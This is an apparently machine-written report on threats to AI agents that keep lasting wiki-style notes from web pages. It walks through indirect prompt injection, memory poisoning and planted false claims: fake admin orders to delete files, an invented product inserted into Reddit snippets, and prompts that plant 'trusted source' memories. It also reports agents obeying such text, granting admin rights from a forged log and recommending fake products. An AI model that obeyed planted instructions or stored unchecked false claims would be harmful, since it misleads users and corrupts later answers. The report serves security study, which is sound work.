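# Plausible false content as a threat to AI agents that build lasting knowledge bases from web pages

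## How an agent turns web pages into lasting notes

Some AI agents read web pages for a user and write what they learn into a knowledge base, a store of notes that they open again weeks or months later. People use these agents to follow a research field, compare companies before a deal, or keep a team's internal documentation current. The agent writes each note in its own words, using one or more sources. When it gets a later question, it checks the notes first, so an answer in July can depend on how the agent worded a note in April.

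### Agents, context windows and sessions

An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a browser and a file editor, over several steps. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines it more briefly as a model using tools in a loop. *Memorix* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes how the loop runs. The model generates text until it produces a request for a tool, for instance to open a web address. The software around the model intercepts the request, carries it out and appends the result to the text the model reads. The model then continues from that longer text and may request another tool.

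The context window is the text a model can read at one time. It holds the user's request, the standing instructions, the earlier steps of the task and any page the agent has just fetched. Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, compares the window to working memory and distinguishes it from the far larger body of text used in training. The largest Claude windows hold a million tokens (words or pieces of words), the length of several long books, but models recall the contents less accurately as the window fills.

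A session is one stretch of work that begins with a fresh context window. The agent loses whatever it learned in the last session unless that information was saved outside the window. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines short-term memory as the state of the current session and long-term memory as what persists across sessions. Larger windows do not remove the need for long-term memory. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey from March 2026, finds that a long window offers no storage between sessions and no way to pick out the relevant parts of months of history.

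An agent's long-term memory is often just a folder of text files. Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives Claude a directory where it can create, edit and delete files, and automatically adds an instruction to check that directory before doing anything else. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, loads the model's own notes at the start of every conversation. Systems differ in what prompts an agent to save something. In an example from Anthropic, Claude kept tallies and maps over thousands of steps of a Pokémon video game. Each time its context window was emptied, it read its notes and continued playing.

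### The LLM wiki

In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published *LLM Wiki* (Karpathy, 2026), a short text that gave this kind of note-keeping a standard form. Users are meant to paste the text, which includes no software, into an agent that then works out the details with them. The text describes three layers.

The bottom layer is a collection of raw sources: articles, papers, images and data files that the agent reads but never changes. The second layer is the wiki, a directory of linked text files containing summaries, comparisons, an overview, and pages on people, organisations and concepts. The agent writes all of these, and the user mostly reads them. The third layer is a file of rules for how the agent should organise the wiki and handle new sources and questions.

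Karpathy names three operations. In *ingest*, the agent reads a source and writes or revises notes from it. In *query*, it answers a question from the wiki, and a good answer can become a new page. In *lint*, a programming term for automatic checks on code, the agent periodically checks the wiki for contradictions between pages, claims that newer sources have superseded, pages that nothing links to, and gaps that a web search might fill. Two files help the agent navigate the wiki. The index lists every page with a one-line summary, and the log records in order what the agent did and when. Karpathy reports that the index alone is enough for navigation up to about a hundred sources and some hundreds of pages.

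Karpathy justifies the scheme by arguing that people abandon wikis because the maintenance grows faster than the value, whereas a model can revise fifteen files in one pass and does not get bored. Karpathy cites personal experience but no measurements. Even so, the pattern spread quickly. By the end of the month, Wen and Ku (2026) had compared four open-source versions with their own in *Knowledge Compounding*, and Nous Research now installs one by default with its Hermes agent.

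### One ingest, from web address to later answer

The Hermes version best shows what happens in practice, because Nous Research's *Llm Wiki* gives the full instructions that the agent loads. For example, a user who keeps a wiki on home heating might give the agent the URL of an article about heat pumps in hard frost.

The agent first reads the file of rules, the index and the last 20 to 30 log entries. Then it fetches the article with a tool that converts the page to plain text, and saves a copy among the raw sources. At the top of the copy it records the address, the date and a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the text. If the user submits the same address again later, the agent computes a new fingerprint and compares it with the old one to see whether the page has changed. If it hasn't, the agent can skip the article.

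The article's text is now in the context window with the user's request, the rules and the index. The instructions next tell the agent to discuss with the user what is interesting and what matters for the subject, but an agent running on a schedule skips this step. The agent then searches the wiki for existing pages on the things the article mentions, so that it can update them where possible and avoid duplicates.

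Next the agent has to decide what to add. Under the default rules, a person, product or concept gets its own page if it appears in at least two sources or is central to one, but not if it is only mentioned in passing. If the article conflicts with an existing note, the agent checks the dates, since newer sources generally supersede older ones. If the contradiction is genuine, it should record both positions and flag the page for the user.

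The agent then writes its notes, which in the heating example might mean revising the manufacturer's page and the page on heat pumps and starting a new one on defrosting. Each page opens with a block of data that lists dates, subject tags, the raw files it draws on and, optionally, a rating of how well supported its claims are. The list of raw files is a simple form of provenance, the record of which source a note came from. If a page combines three or more sources, the rules also call for a marker at the end of each paragraph whose claims come from a particular one. Finally, the agent adds new pages to the index, writes a line in the log and gives the user a list of every file it created or changed.

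One source can therefore affect many pages. Nous Research expects 5 to 15 pages per source and calls this the desired effect. Wen and Ku's agent system, Qing Claw, produced nine pages from a PDF manual of about 65,000 characters: one summarizing the manual, three on people and things, and five on concepts.

An ingest produces what looks like competent office work. A public knowledge base about agent-run note systems contains *Ingest*, a report made from Karpathy's text on the day it appeared. The report classifies the source as a conceptual essay, summarises the argument in a paragraph, links it to existing notes, lists ideas worth extracting and ends with limitations. One of these limitations is a good objection to the whole pattern, which gives the system no way to tell whether a given summary or revision is any good.

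Karpathy leaves that check to the user and prefers to ingest sources one at a time, reading the summaries and guiding what the agent emphasizes. The same text also allows for ingesting many sources at once with less supervision. Qing Claw runs an ingest every day on a timer, so a note can be saved without anyone ever comparing it with the web page.

Three weeks later the heating user opens a new session and asks which models still work at minus 15 degrees. The agent rereads the rules, the index and the recent log, opens the wiki pages that look relevant, and writes an answer citing the ones it used. The saved copy of the article is still in its folder, but the query procedure doesn't require the agent to open it.

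People who use agents for work keep such notes so that the agent doesn't have to reread every source. *Karpathy's LLM Wiki as Agent Memory* (Jones, 2026) describes a wiki for planning several international conferences with thousands of speakers and sessions. To track trends, the agent reads discussion threads across the web and writes a summary page for each batch instead of keeping every post and comment. In later sessions, it starts from the summary and follows links to the original material only when it needs to.

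### What changes when the synthesis is kept

The older way of giving a model access to documents is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, which goes back to a 2020 paper by Patrick Lewis and colleagues. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) describes the usual setup. Software splits the documents into passages in advance and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question arrives, the software finds the passages closest to it in meaning and adds them to the prompt, and the model writes an answer from them. The reader can check that answer against the passages.

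RAG of this kind keeps nothing from one question to the next. As *Beyond Memory* (2026) puts it, the system compiles nothing between sessions. If five documents bear on a question, the model has to piece them together each time. A wiki does the piecing together once, at ingest, and keeps the result. (The contrast is less sharp in newer systems, where an agent decides for itself what to search for and when, but there too the search can go to the original documents.)

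Compiling sources into a wiki can improve an agent's answers. *Retrieval as Reasoning* (2026) reports that linked wiki pages beat retrieval of separate passages on knowledge-intensive questions, and that the advantage grew with the depth of reasoning required. Cochran (2026), in *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki*, ran a smaller comparison with predictions registered beforehand. Claude Opus 4.7 answered the same 13 questions about 24 research papers twice, once with RAG and once by browsing a wiki it had compiled from them, and two other models scored the answers. On the four questions that required the most synthesis, the wiki answers scored 6.6 points higher on a ten-point scale for connecting one paper with another. They also used about 21 times as many tokens per question, and a RAG variant that broke each question into parts closed most of the gap with fewer tokens. The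 sizes of these effects are uncertain because the test had so few questions.

In Cochran's study, two people checked a sample of 100 claims against the evidence cited for them. They judged 78 per cent of the RAG claims supported. For the wiki, one annotator judged 78 per cent supported and the other 86 per cent. The RAG and wiki scores are not directly comparable, because a RAG answer cites a passage from the original paper, while a wiki answer cites a wiki page that the model wrote. If that page misrepresents the paper, an answer can match the page perfectly and still be wrong. Cochran did not measure how faithful the pages were to the papers and names that as the main question for future work.

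An agent may lose information when it turns a web page into a note. Zhou and colleagues tested 12 memory systems and found that every layer of compression, summarising or fact extraction discards information. A later session that reads only the note will miss any qualification the agent left out. The agent could return to the source, and some designs make that easy. *SearchWiki* (2026), for example, links each summary to the exact parsed pages of the original documents behind it. But an agent may not follow these links, since a note that looks clear and complete gives it little reason to.

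Wen and Ku's small test shows this dependence. They asked their wiki agent four questions about a software developer and restarted the program before the third. The wiki had too little information to answer the third question, so the agent searched the web and added five facts to the developer's page. The fourth question took a new angle, asking what the developer had done before joining OpenAI, and the agent answered it by reading only that page. Wen and Ku rightly count this as a benefit of the earlier search, but it also means that the fourth answer was only as good as the notes the agent had taken from the web for the third.

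### Write, retrieval and use

A claim on a web page must pass through three stages to affect a later session. The agent first stores the claim in a note (*write*). A later session then loads that note into its context window (*retrieval*), and the note changes an answer or an action (*use*). Much time can pass between write and retrieval. *Agent Memory* (2026) describes maintenance as weak or absent in many current systems, where entries accumulate with no rule for retiring old ones.

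Content that gets through one stage may not get through the next, so experiments need to measure the stages separately. *MemSecBench* (2026), a security benchmark for agent memory, scores writing to memory on its own, scores recall together with its consequences, and tests whether the agent can remove one entry without damaging the valid ones around it.

Retrieval can miss relevant notes even when everything in the store is sound. Zhang and colleagues tested three existing memory systems on related programming tasks that drew on a shared history. The best system retrieved 79 per cent of that history in the first recall of every task that needed it, and the weakest retrieved 58 per cent. *The Price of Safety* (2026) observes that retrieval ranks memories by similarity without checking whether they are trustworthy, and that an agent has no reason to suspect what its own memory returns.

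Agents can also fail in how they use text. In another of Zhang and colleagues' tests, agents ignored a rule about which instruction took priority, under every piece of agent software tested. More often, a model relies on text that it would have done better without. Zhang and colleagues gave models programming tasks for a particular version of the Torch software library. The models passed 71.1 per cent of the tasks with no documentation, 75.6 per cent with documentation for the right version, and 37.8 per cent with genuine documentation for the wrong version.

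## How false content differs from hidden instructions

People who can change a page that an agent reads can try to mislead the agent by planting instructions for it to follow or false information for it to accept as true. Security researchers studied planted instructions first, and most of their tests and defences still deal with them.

### Instructions and data

Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced the term *indirect prompt injection* in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, prompt injection usually meant that a user typed text into an application to make the model ignore its original instructions. Greshake and colleagues showed that an outsider could do this by placing the text in a web page, email or code repository that the application would later read. The attack works because the user's request and the retrieved page share one context window, and the model may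 follow instructions from either. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) uses much the same definition for current web agents.

A *destructive injection* is an indirect prompt injection that results in a visible action, such as deleting files or sending data. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a research assistant to summarise a public web page. The page contains a fake order from an administrator to delete every summary stored on the account. If the agent obeys, the summaries disappear.

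Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, argues that an attacker can mislead an agent without any instructions, by supplying biased or false information or by leaving out important details. Schlichtkrull calls this an *attack by content*. It succeeds when the agent comes to believe something false and reasons from it. The paper sorts attacks by how the text reaches the model and by whether it works as an instruction or as data:

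| | Direct: the user types the text | Indirect: the agent finds the text in outside material |
|---|---|---|
| **Malicious instructions** | Prompt injection: a user orders the model to drop its rules | Indirect prompt injection: a web page contains an order to send money |
| **Malicious data** | Persuasive adversarial prompt: a user invents a story that makes a forbidden request seem harmless | Attack by content: a web page advertises a benefit that does not exist |

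Some attacks by content are crude scams that a careful reader would reject. A knowledge base is more exposed to *plausible false content*. Such content would pass for a legitimate source, and an agent writes a normal-looking note from it.

### Levels of intent

Much of the false material online has no attacker behind it. Schlichtkrull distinguishes four levels of intent. The lowest is incidental falsehood, such as a rumour that people repeat in good faith. Satirists write falsehoods on purpose but don't want to fool anyone. Disinformation is written to fool people, and *botbait* is disinformation written specifically to fool AI agents.

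Schlichtkrull's example of botbait comes from eBay in early 2025, when resellers were asking up to $9,000 for the RTX 5090 graphics card. People posted fake listings for the card that warned human readers not to buy but could still trick an automated buyer. Schlichtkrull expects botbait to spread because people may have fewer qualms about cheating a machine than a person. This is a guess based on research into attitudes to robots, and the paper has no count of cases. Botbait of this kind doesn't have to be plausible to people. Anyone who opened the listing would see through it, but someone who read only an agent's note about it might not.

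The intent behind false material affects how often it appears and which subjects it covers, but an agent's notes tend not to record that intent. An agent that misses the joke in a satirical article will write down the article's claims as facts, in the same form it would use for disinformation.

### Why a false note can look normal

The case for treating false content as a separate threat rests on three premises:

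1. Many defences look for commands in the text or for unauthorised actions by the agent.
2. Plausible false content contains no command.
3. Writing a note is the action the user asked for.

If all three are true, nothing abnormal is visible at the moment when the agent writes the false note.

The first premise has good experimental support. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 90 simulated office, software and marketplace tasks. Each was a one-off task that ended in an action, so the results don't measure effects on lasting notes. In one task, the user asks the agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to base the refund on the platform's order record, which authorises $899.99. The buyer has planted material in the dispute evidence to get $1,074.99. The researchers wrote six versions of this material. One was an order to pay the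 higher sum, and the other five were false claims about the refund policy, the consequences of paying less, the amounts the system could process, what the displayed figure covered, or the total already authorised.

With no defence in place, hidden instructions succeeded in 15.0 per cent of runs, false claims about rules in 21.2 per cent, and false claims about the current state of affairs in 18.6 per cent. A defence that detects and removes injected text cut the rate for hidden instructions to 2.4 per cent, but the rate for false claims about the state of affairs fell only to 12.1 per cent. Restricting the agent's tool calls hardly helped, lowering the overall attack success rate from 17.0 to 15.4 per cent, because an inflated refund uses the same tool as a correct one. Such weaknesses affect many defences but not all, since some systems track where each value came from. However, the one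 in this test let agents finish only 13.3 per cent of ordinary tasks.

Most of the planted claims failed even without a defence, but in every task the user had named the record or procedure that settled the question. Two of the models cited that authority in about 99 per cent of the cases where they openly resisted a planted claim. An agent that ingests a web page often has no such record to check it against, because the page is itself the source.

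The second premise is true of the wording, but a text's wording doesn't reliably show what it does. Many harmless pages contain commands. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of a recipe with an oven temperature, which an agent should follow if the user has asked it to cook the dish. One of Siu's co-authors also went through all 45 injected tasks in two standard security benchmarks and, for each, could think of a routine situation in which a user might want exactly that action.

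Conversely, a statement of fact can have the same effect as a command. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, describe an email that asks for a travel refund and mentions that the department head has approved it. The agent needs to know whether the approval is real, and it can't tell from the grammar. Two classifiers they tested on emails with and without such claims of authority did about as well as chance.

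Whether the third premise holds depends on the agent. A user who asks for an ingest wants the agent to write notes, so a rule about permitted actions has nothing to block. A chat assistant with a personal memory is different because its user may have asked only for a summary, not a saved entry. Other agents save whatever fits a standing policy, and these policies vary widely. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, planted false facts without commands and then inspected the lasting memory of two agents running the same model. OpenClaw had stored the planted content in 8.3 per cent of tests, and Hermes, which saves more freely, had stored it in 64.5 per cent.

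Siu and colleagues would dispute the third premise on other grounds. They count a poisoned memory entry as a violation from the moment it is written, because information has crossed a boundary it should not have. That makes sense for a help-desk agent whose memory should hold only verified records. In a wiki made from web pages, though, every accurate note crosses the same boundary, so the crossing doesn't distinguish false notes from accurate ones.

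The conclusion holds if "visible" means visible in the page's wording and the agent's behaviour. The claim is still false, and someone with independent evidence could find that out. A short proof by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian shows why such evidence matters. It is about actions in general, but it applies to writing a note. Suppose a claim is true in one situation and false in another, and everything the agent can read or verify is the same in both. The agent must then record the claim with the same probability, *p*, in each. It records the falsehood with probability *p* and leaves out the truth with probability 1 − *p*, so the two error rates add up to 1. A more cautious agent therefore records fewer falsehoods only by leaving out more truths.

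The proof does not show that agents are always in this position. A second source, a question to the user or a cryptographic signature may let an agent tell the two situations apart, but the evidence has to come from somewhere other than the page. For example, an agent reading about a heat pump's performance in frost could look for an independent laboratory test.

The agent may not get a better chance to catch the falsehood later. *Zombie Agents* (2026) points out that filters on incoming text no longer apply once the agent has accepted an entry into memory.

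### Strong and weak signals

Dash and colleagues distinguish strong-signal from weak-signal attacks, which is more useful in practice than distinguishing instructions from data. A *strong-signal attack* contains a pattern that a filter could find in the raw text, such as an order to remember something or a trigger that activates when the user says yes. A *weak-signal attack* has no such pattern, and its wording looks like that of legitimate content. The agent stores it because it meets the agent's criteria for what to keep.

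The two distinctions only partly overlap. Dash and colleagues count repetition as a strong signal, but an attacker can use it without giving any commands. The attacker may repeat a claim across several inputs so that the agent treats it as important when it condenses its history into memory. Their weak-signal attacks include fabricated records of past successes, which take the form of data but lead the agent to copy a harmful procedure.

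Most plausible false content gives a filter little to detect, because it has to pass for ordinary material. An attacker can also add a hidden instruction to a page of false claims, but the instruction then gives the filter something to find.

### What each kind of attack leaves behind

A destructive injection and a false note differ in what there is to notice, who can notice it and what it takes to repair the damage:

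| | Destructive injection | Plausible false content |
|---|---|---|
| **What can be observed** | A missing file, a payment or a sent message | A note that resembles the others |
| **When** | Usually during the session or soon after | When someone checks the claim, or when a later answer goes wrong |
| **By whom** | The user, monitoring software or whoever receives the data | Someone who knows the subject or compares the note with independent sources |
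| **How to undo it** | Restore a backup or reverse a payment; leaked data is gone for good | Correct the note, then find the pages, answers and decisions that relied on it |

The effects of false content are not always easier or harder to undo than those of hidden instructions. If a hidden instruction makes an agent leak a password, the password cannot be made secret again. Deleting a false note takes a second, but someone must first realize that it is false, and the longer that takes, the more work may depend on it.

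Security writers often distinguish false content from hidden instructions by how long the effects last. *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) cites the threat analyst David Kasabji, who explains that the effect of a prompt injection typically ends with the conversation, whereas an assistant may recall a planted fact weeks later. This is right about the attacker's influence but not about the damage, since a file deleted because of an injection stays deleted after the session closes.

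An injected instruction can be as hard to notice from its results as a false claim. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, tested assistants that make recommendations without being asked. A company planted general directions in its own product description, telling the assistant to favour the product and relate it to the user's needs, but changed no facts about the product. With GPT-5 as the assistant, the share of simulated users who agreed to the product rose on average by 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in three test environments. The recommendations could be relevant and factually correct, and the assistant stayed within its permissions. The study tested instructions and one-off recommendations.

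### Cases on the border

Schlichtkrull compares two offers of airline tickets at £100. In one, the seller tells the agent to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper. This is a malicious instruction, and an agent that obeys it fails the user whether or not the £100 price is real. The other offer contains only information, a promise to refund 90 per cent of the price after three days. If the promise is true, the ticket costs £10 and the agent should probably buy it, but an agent that reasons correctly will still buy the wrong ticket if the seller is lying.

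An agent that copied the instruction into its knowledge base would produce an odd sentence that a reader might question. If it recorded the refund offer instead, it would write that the ticket costs £10 after the refund, and the ticket would look cheapest in every later price comparison until someone checked the figure.

A false "standard procedure" is harder to classify. In an example from Dash and colleagues, a network administration document gives the standard way to stay connected to the Wi-Fi as re-entering one's credentials at an outside address. The agent stores this as network policy. The sentence is phrased as a statement of fact, but anyone who relies on it will hand over a password. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* would call this an injection only if the source lacked authority and the resulting action did not serve the user's goal. Entering the password seems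 to serve the goal of staying online, so anyone applying this test must already know the procedure is false to recognize the injection.

Zhang, Bertran and colleagues have a better test for this case, which is whether a source has the authority to decide the matter in question. The organisation's IT department can set the Wi-Fi procedure, but an outsider who contributes a document cannot, regardless of how either words it. The test is harder to apply to the open web, where there is no appointed authority on questions such as which heat pump works best in frost. A manufacturer knows its own product best but also has a reason to exaggerate.

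In *Manipulating AI memory for profit*, Microsoft (2026) reports that its security researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to plant promotional entries in assistants' memories. The companies placed these prompts behind buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking a button opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, which asked it to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Some prompts added whole passages of marketing copy. All the companies were real businesses, in fields that included health, finance and law.

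These prompts don't fit neatly into Schlichtkrull's table. They arrive through the user's own input box, as a direct attack would, but the user didn't write them. Greshake and colleagues described something similar in 2023, warning that attackers could trick users into pasting in a malicious prompt. The prompts are also plainly strong-signal. Microsoft advises security teams to search links for words such as "remember" and "trusted source".

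Once the assistant has obeyed the hidden instruction, the signal is gone and only a favourable opinion of a company remains, which looks like a preference the user might have expressed. Microsoft adds that an assistant that trusts a site may also trust the site's comments and forums, where anyone can write. Users can inspect and delete saved memories, but they have to suspect something first. The study counted attempts and did not measure how many users' assistants stored the entries. Microsoft also found that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviour previously reported in its own Copilot no longer occurred.

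The last case is an honest mistake. Suppose the article on heat pumps gives a minimum temperature of minus 25 degrees because its author misread a data sheet. The agent records the figure, and in July the user buys the wrong heat pump. A deliberate lie by the manufacturer would have led to the same note and purchase, and the user would correct the note in the same way. But a dishonest manufacturer has reason to repeat the figure elsewhere and to change tactics when someone starts checking, while an author who misread one data sheet has no reason to do either.

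### Is this just misinformation?

Attacks by content are largely ordinary misinformation. Schlichtkrull describes the web as already full of such attacks, made by people to fool other people, and proposes defending agents with existing methods of automated fact-checking. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues similarly call a false claim misinformation rather than injection when the source has the authority to decide the matter, and they note that detecting it ordinarily takes independent evidence.

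People who visit a dubious page see its layout, its advertisements and the site around it, while people who ask an agent see the agent's wording instead. Greshake and colleagues warned that people may accept manipulated information more readily when a model presents it in a confident, authoritative tone. An agent that keeps notes can also repeat a claim to people who never visited the page. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind study exposes six traps* reports that Google DeepMind researchers treat slanted content and poisoned long-term memory as separate classes of attack from hidden commands. The falsehoods may be old, but advice written for human readers of web pages does not cover what happens to false claims in an agent's notes.

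### Do false beliefs matter only through actions?

Another objection is that guarding actions should be enough, because a false note harms nobody until someone acts on it. That premise is true, and guarding actions works well when the action is unusual, such as a large payment to a new account.

In most uses of a knowledge base, however, the agent is doing its ordinary work, such as answering a question or recommending a product. The harmful step may also happen outside the system. Schlichtkrull notes that an attacker may want to influence the user through the agent, and controls on the agent's tools cannot stop a user from buying the wrong heat pump.

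By the time the agent acts, the falsehood may also have become part of the record people use to judge the action. Siu and colleagues describe a help-desk agent that investigates a failed login and finds a log entry, from a forged sender, that names the user as a verified administrator. The agent grants administrator rights and saves the new status to its memory. In a later session, it trusts that user's requests more because of the saved record. Someone who reviewed only the later session would see an agent helping a registered administrator.

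## Planted false claims on the pages agents read

A false claim on a web page can mislead an agent and enter its knowledge base only if the agent reads the claim (*exposure*) and includes it in what it writes (*acceptance*). Exposure doesn't always lead to acceptance, because an agent may leave out a claim it has read.

A single success rate for an attack combines how often agents find a false page with how often they accept its claim, and these two rates can differ widely. In *Poisoning the Well*, Salesforce researchers wrote fabricated documents that gave wrong answers to 641 hard questions, each of which takes several searches to solve. When the researchers forced a document into the search results, agents gave the planted answer about 80 per cent of the time. When agents had to find the documents themselves among more than 100,000 genuine ones, the larger of the two models tested gave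 the planted answer 22.9 per cent of the time. The documents contained no hidden instructions, and the agents gave one-off answers rather than building a knowledge base.

### The same pages keep coming back

An agent may run dozens of searches to research a question, but Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that differently worded searches often lead to the same few pages. An outsider may therefore be able to expose an agent to a false claim without predicting how it will word its searches.

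The researchers studied deep-research agents, which run many searches on a question and write a report with citations. Three of these were open academic systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. All three used the same search service and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write the reports. The researchers gave each system 16 questions and ten rewordings of each, 176 in total, to see what stayed the same when only the phrasing changed. The questions covered 11 topics, such as cancelling an internet contract, antivirus software and brunch in Detroit.

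User-generated content (pages that the public can add to) made up between 16.7 and 23.4 per cent of the web addresses the systems retrieved, and more than half of it came from Reddit. For every system, at least 10 of the 11 topics had a user-generated page that turned up for two or more questions. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 versions of a question comparing two vacuum cleaners. Someone can therefore reach people asking about a topic by commenting on a page that turns up repeatedly, without having to guess their questions.

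Zhang and colleagues chose topics where people value advice from other users and where manipulation could be profitable, so these shares don't represent web searches in general. Even in this sample, questions about weight-loss supplements led to almost no recurring public pages.

### Thirteen words in a search snippet

For each topic, the researchers invented a product, business or service and had a model write a sentence of about 13 words promoting it. This false advertisement contained no commands to the agent. They inserted it without publishing anything, using software that intercepted the search results on the way to the agent. If the results included a chosen page, the software added the sentence to that page's snippet, the extract of about 25 words that a search engine shows under a link.

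The results for altering a single page per topic were as follows:

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Runs in which the agent received the altered snippet** | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| **Reports that cited the altered page** | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| **Reports that named the invention** | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| **Reports that named it, counting only exposed runs** | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

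No report named an invention unless the agent had received the altered snippet, so the overall rate is the product of exposure and acceptance:

P(named) = P(exposed) × P(named, given exposed)

For Co-STORM this is 0.606 × 0.506 = 0.307, or 30.7 per cent of reports.

According to the study's abstract, 38 to 51 per cent of reports cited the planted text. In the detailed results, that range is the share of exposed runs in which the report named the invention (the last row of the table). The share of all reports is 22 to 37 per cent. Triedman gave a similar range, 20 to 40 per cent, in a July 2026 interview with Indicator, a publication on digital investigations, and put the cost at two cents per run.

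A report counted as a success if it contained the invented name, whether or not it recommended the product. The published examples do read as recommendations. One report presented a non-existent dating app as the top choice for divorced men over 50, and another listed a non-existent cryptocurrency among newer coins worth considering.

More exposure didn't always lead to more acceptance. When the researchers altered every result from one subreddit (a Reddit forum) instead of a single page, STORM's exposure rose to 90.3 per cent and it named the invention in 51.4 per cent of reports. OmniThink's exposure rose more steeply, from 57.4 to 86.4 per cent, but the share of its reports naming the invention fell slightly, from 21.7 to 20.0 per cent. OmniThink keeps only the three passages most similar to each section of its report, which often meant dropping the planted sentence.

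The agents worked from snippets because Reddit blocks simple attempts to fetch whole threads. In another test, Zhang and colleagues supplied full threads from an archive and added a passage of about 130 words at the end. This test is closer to an ingest, where the agent reads the page itself. The planted passage made up at most 3.9 per cent of the retrieved text, but exposed agents still named the invention in 29.7 to 52.5 per cent of runs.

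The study can't show how well the attack would work on the best current systems, because GPT-4o-mini is far weaker than the models people now use for research. The researchers couldn't alter search results inside commercial products, so they could only count those products' citations. Of the 748 citations in 176 reports from OpenAI's deep-research product, three were to user-generated pages. For Google's Gemini equivalent, the count was 623 out of 5,157, or 12.1 per cent. An agent may read pages that it doesn't cite, but on these figures a Reddit comment is much less likely to influence OpenAI's product than Google's. The researchers also didn't test how long a planted comment would survive Reddit's moderators.

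These systems also wrote one-off reports. An agent that keeps a knowledge base might accept planted claims more or less often. An agent writing a report has a reason to leave out whatever doesn't help answer the question, while a note is supposed to record what the page contains.

### An invented roadside service and an invented cryptocurrency

The systems named some inventions much more often than others. After exposure, Co-STORM named an invented roadside-assistance company in 66.7 per cent of runs, STORM in all of them and OmniThink in 45 per cent. The figures for an invented cryptocurrency were 30, 0 and 22.2 per cent respectively. Zhang and colleagues suspect that one more breakdown service fits easily into a discussion of alternatives to a well-known provider, while models are less likely to accept an unknown coin.

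The amount of competing material might explain the gap just as well. An agent asked which cryptocurrency to buy will find many pages about Bitcoin and Ethereum, but one asked about roadside assistance in Minneapolis will find far fewer relevant pages. The study didn't vary the two factors separately, and it had only 11 questions on roadside assistance and 22 on cryptocurrency.

The main experiment produced almost no evidence about supplements because the systems rarely retrieved the altered pages. After Reddit moderators reported real attempts at manipulation, the researchers ran a separate test on 460 questions adapted from supplement forums, about compounds with little good evidence for them. The planted text promoted a compound that doesn't exist. Co-STORM received the text for 99 of the questions and named the compound in 46 reports. That was 10 per cent of all reports and 46.5 per cent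 of those where it had received the text, close to the 50.6 per cent in the main experiment. The overall rate was lower than in the main experiment because the questions were more varied and the altered pages came up less often.

### What makes a planted claim easy to accept

In 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, Triedman says that a short snippet can be particularly convincing to a language model if it closely resembles the user's question. Zhang adds that models treat a random Reddit comment almost the same as an article on a government website.

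In the Salesforce test, agents ran fewer searches and reported more confidence in their answers once they had found a document that seemed to satisfy every condition in the question. From then on they searched to confirm the answer they already had, and they often gave it even when they found no support. An agent's stated confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether someone has misled it.

Specific detail also seems to help false claims succeed. "Works well in the cold" gives an agent little to record about a heat pump, whereas an exact minimum temperature looks like a measurement. Park, Choi and Nam (2026) noticed in pilot rounds for *Poisoned Playbooks* that false technical write-ups often succeeded when they included invented measurements. They did not test this feature separately, so its effect is uncertain.

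An agent is also more likely to accept a false claim when nothing contradicts it. Even without planted documents, the larger model answered only 21.9 per cent of the hard Salesforce questions correctly, so it usually had no good answer to set against the false one. Discussing AI shopping advice in The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026), Qing Xiao, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, says niche topics are easy to manipulate because the AI has very little data to work with.

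A test on the live web fits this explanation. Southern (2026) reports in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* that researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools tend to cite. Four tools that search the English-language web cited it within a week, but posts on other topics mostly failed. Nobody else had written about the invented concept, so the posts about it had no competition.

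### The verification boundary

Sometimes an agent cannot refute a claim, however carefully it reads. Park and colleagues studied this with security agents, which look up write-ups of software flaws and use them to plan how to test a system. The researchers planted write-ups that each contained a false technical claim, and counted an attack as successful when the agent's plan came to depend on that claim. The claims were plain falsehoods, and the agents used them in one-off tasks.

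Agents rejected some claims every time and adopted others every time. Park and colleagues explain the pattern with a *verification boundary*, which sorts claims by the evidence an agent could use against them. Let *S* be the material in front of the agent, such as source code, and *K* what the model learned in training. The boundary has three levels:

| Level | Can the agent refute the claim? | What agents did |
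|---|---|---|
| **1. Code-verifiable** | Yes, from *S* | Rejected nearly all such claims |
| **2. Knowledge-verifiable** | Not from *S*, but a model with enough knowledge can judge it from *K* | Stronger models rejected claims that weaker ones adopted |
| **3. Runtime-dependent** | No, because it depends on how outside software behaves when it runs | Adopted nearly all such claims |

The researchers then tested Claude Opus 4.6 with false claims about 11 real software flaws. The model rejected the claims about three well-documented flaws, including Log4Shell. It adopted the claims about seven flaws that came to light after its training, all of which concerned runtime behaviour. An earlier model had adopted the claim about the last flaw, which was in the database software Redis, but Opus 4.6 rejected it based on its knowledge of how that part of Redis works.

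Better models can thus move a claim from level 3 to level 2. They can't deduce a fact that is in neither their context nor their training data. They could look for it, but none of the agents tried to check the exact software version or run the program.

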